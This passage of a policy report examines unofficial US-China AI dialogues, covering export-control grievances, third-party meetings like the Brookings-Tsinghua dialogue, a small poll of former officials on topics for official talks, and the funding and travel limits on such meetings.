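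Tariffs are a smaller obstacle for these companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that several people at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 told Asia Society that tariffs had receded as a concern, and that their main grievances were now export controls and blacklists. The goodwill gesture they requested most often was removing companies from a blacklist. Some also argued that limits on computing power make Chinese AI less safe because they leave laboratories with less for testing. They may be right, but Chinese companies would want more chips in any case, and Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own.

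Most known contact between American and Chinese AI companies happens at meetings organised by third parties. For example, Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic director, chaired a session of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in Munich in February 2025. There is no known arrangement for an American and a Chinese laboratory to warn each other directly about a dangerous model, which makes the planned government channel more important.

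### Whether the meetings amount to progress

People who join unofficial dialogues may overestimate what governments will do. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials thought talks were more likely than not to be productive on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

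The poll is only suggestive because it covered just 13 people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts. The former officials may also be too pessimistic because they spent years in talks that failed. But they know better than most scientists how a sensible proposal can get blocked within a government.

Kimmel also warns that both governments may want to "talk but do nothing". Talks let them look responsible, add an item to a list of summit achievements, or delay binding rules. He was writing about official talks, but unofficial ones can be tempting for similar reasons. A think tank can report another round to its donors, and a government can cite its scholars' meetings when critics ask what it is doing about AI. Edelman insists that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake. Ryan Hass of Brookings says progress is "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others moving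 things forward quickly.

Counting meetings cannot settle this disagreement. Better evidence would be a laboratory that changed how it tests models because of something it learned from the other country, or a government that adopted a definition from the glossary. The Lima statement comes closest, but it probably did not require either military to change anything.

It is also hard to bring the right people together. Much of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is made up of former officials and security scholars, who are better able to discuss escalation than to compare test methods. Asia Society finds a similar split inside both governments, where the agencies that know how to test models are often not the ones with the authority to act on the results.

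Private funding protects the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue from budget cuts in Washington and Beijing, but a series with only a few donors could end if one lost interest. Travel restrictions could also disrupt it. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Meeting in Munich, Dubai or Singapore avoids that problem, but would not help if China banned them from traveling abroad.

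Beijing could therefore stop most of these meetings if it wanted to. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings told an audience in October 2026 that a "green light from the top in China" matters even when official talks are limited. The meetings continued in April 2025, which suggests that Beijing was willing to let its experts talk to Americans about AI even while it was matching Trump's tariffs.
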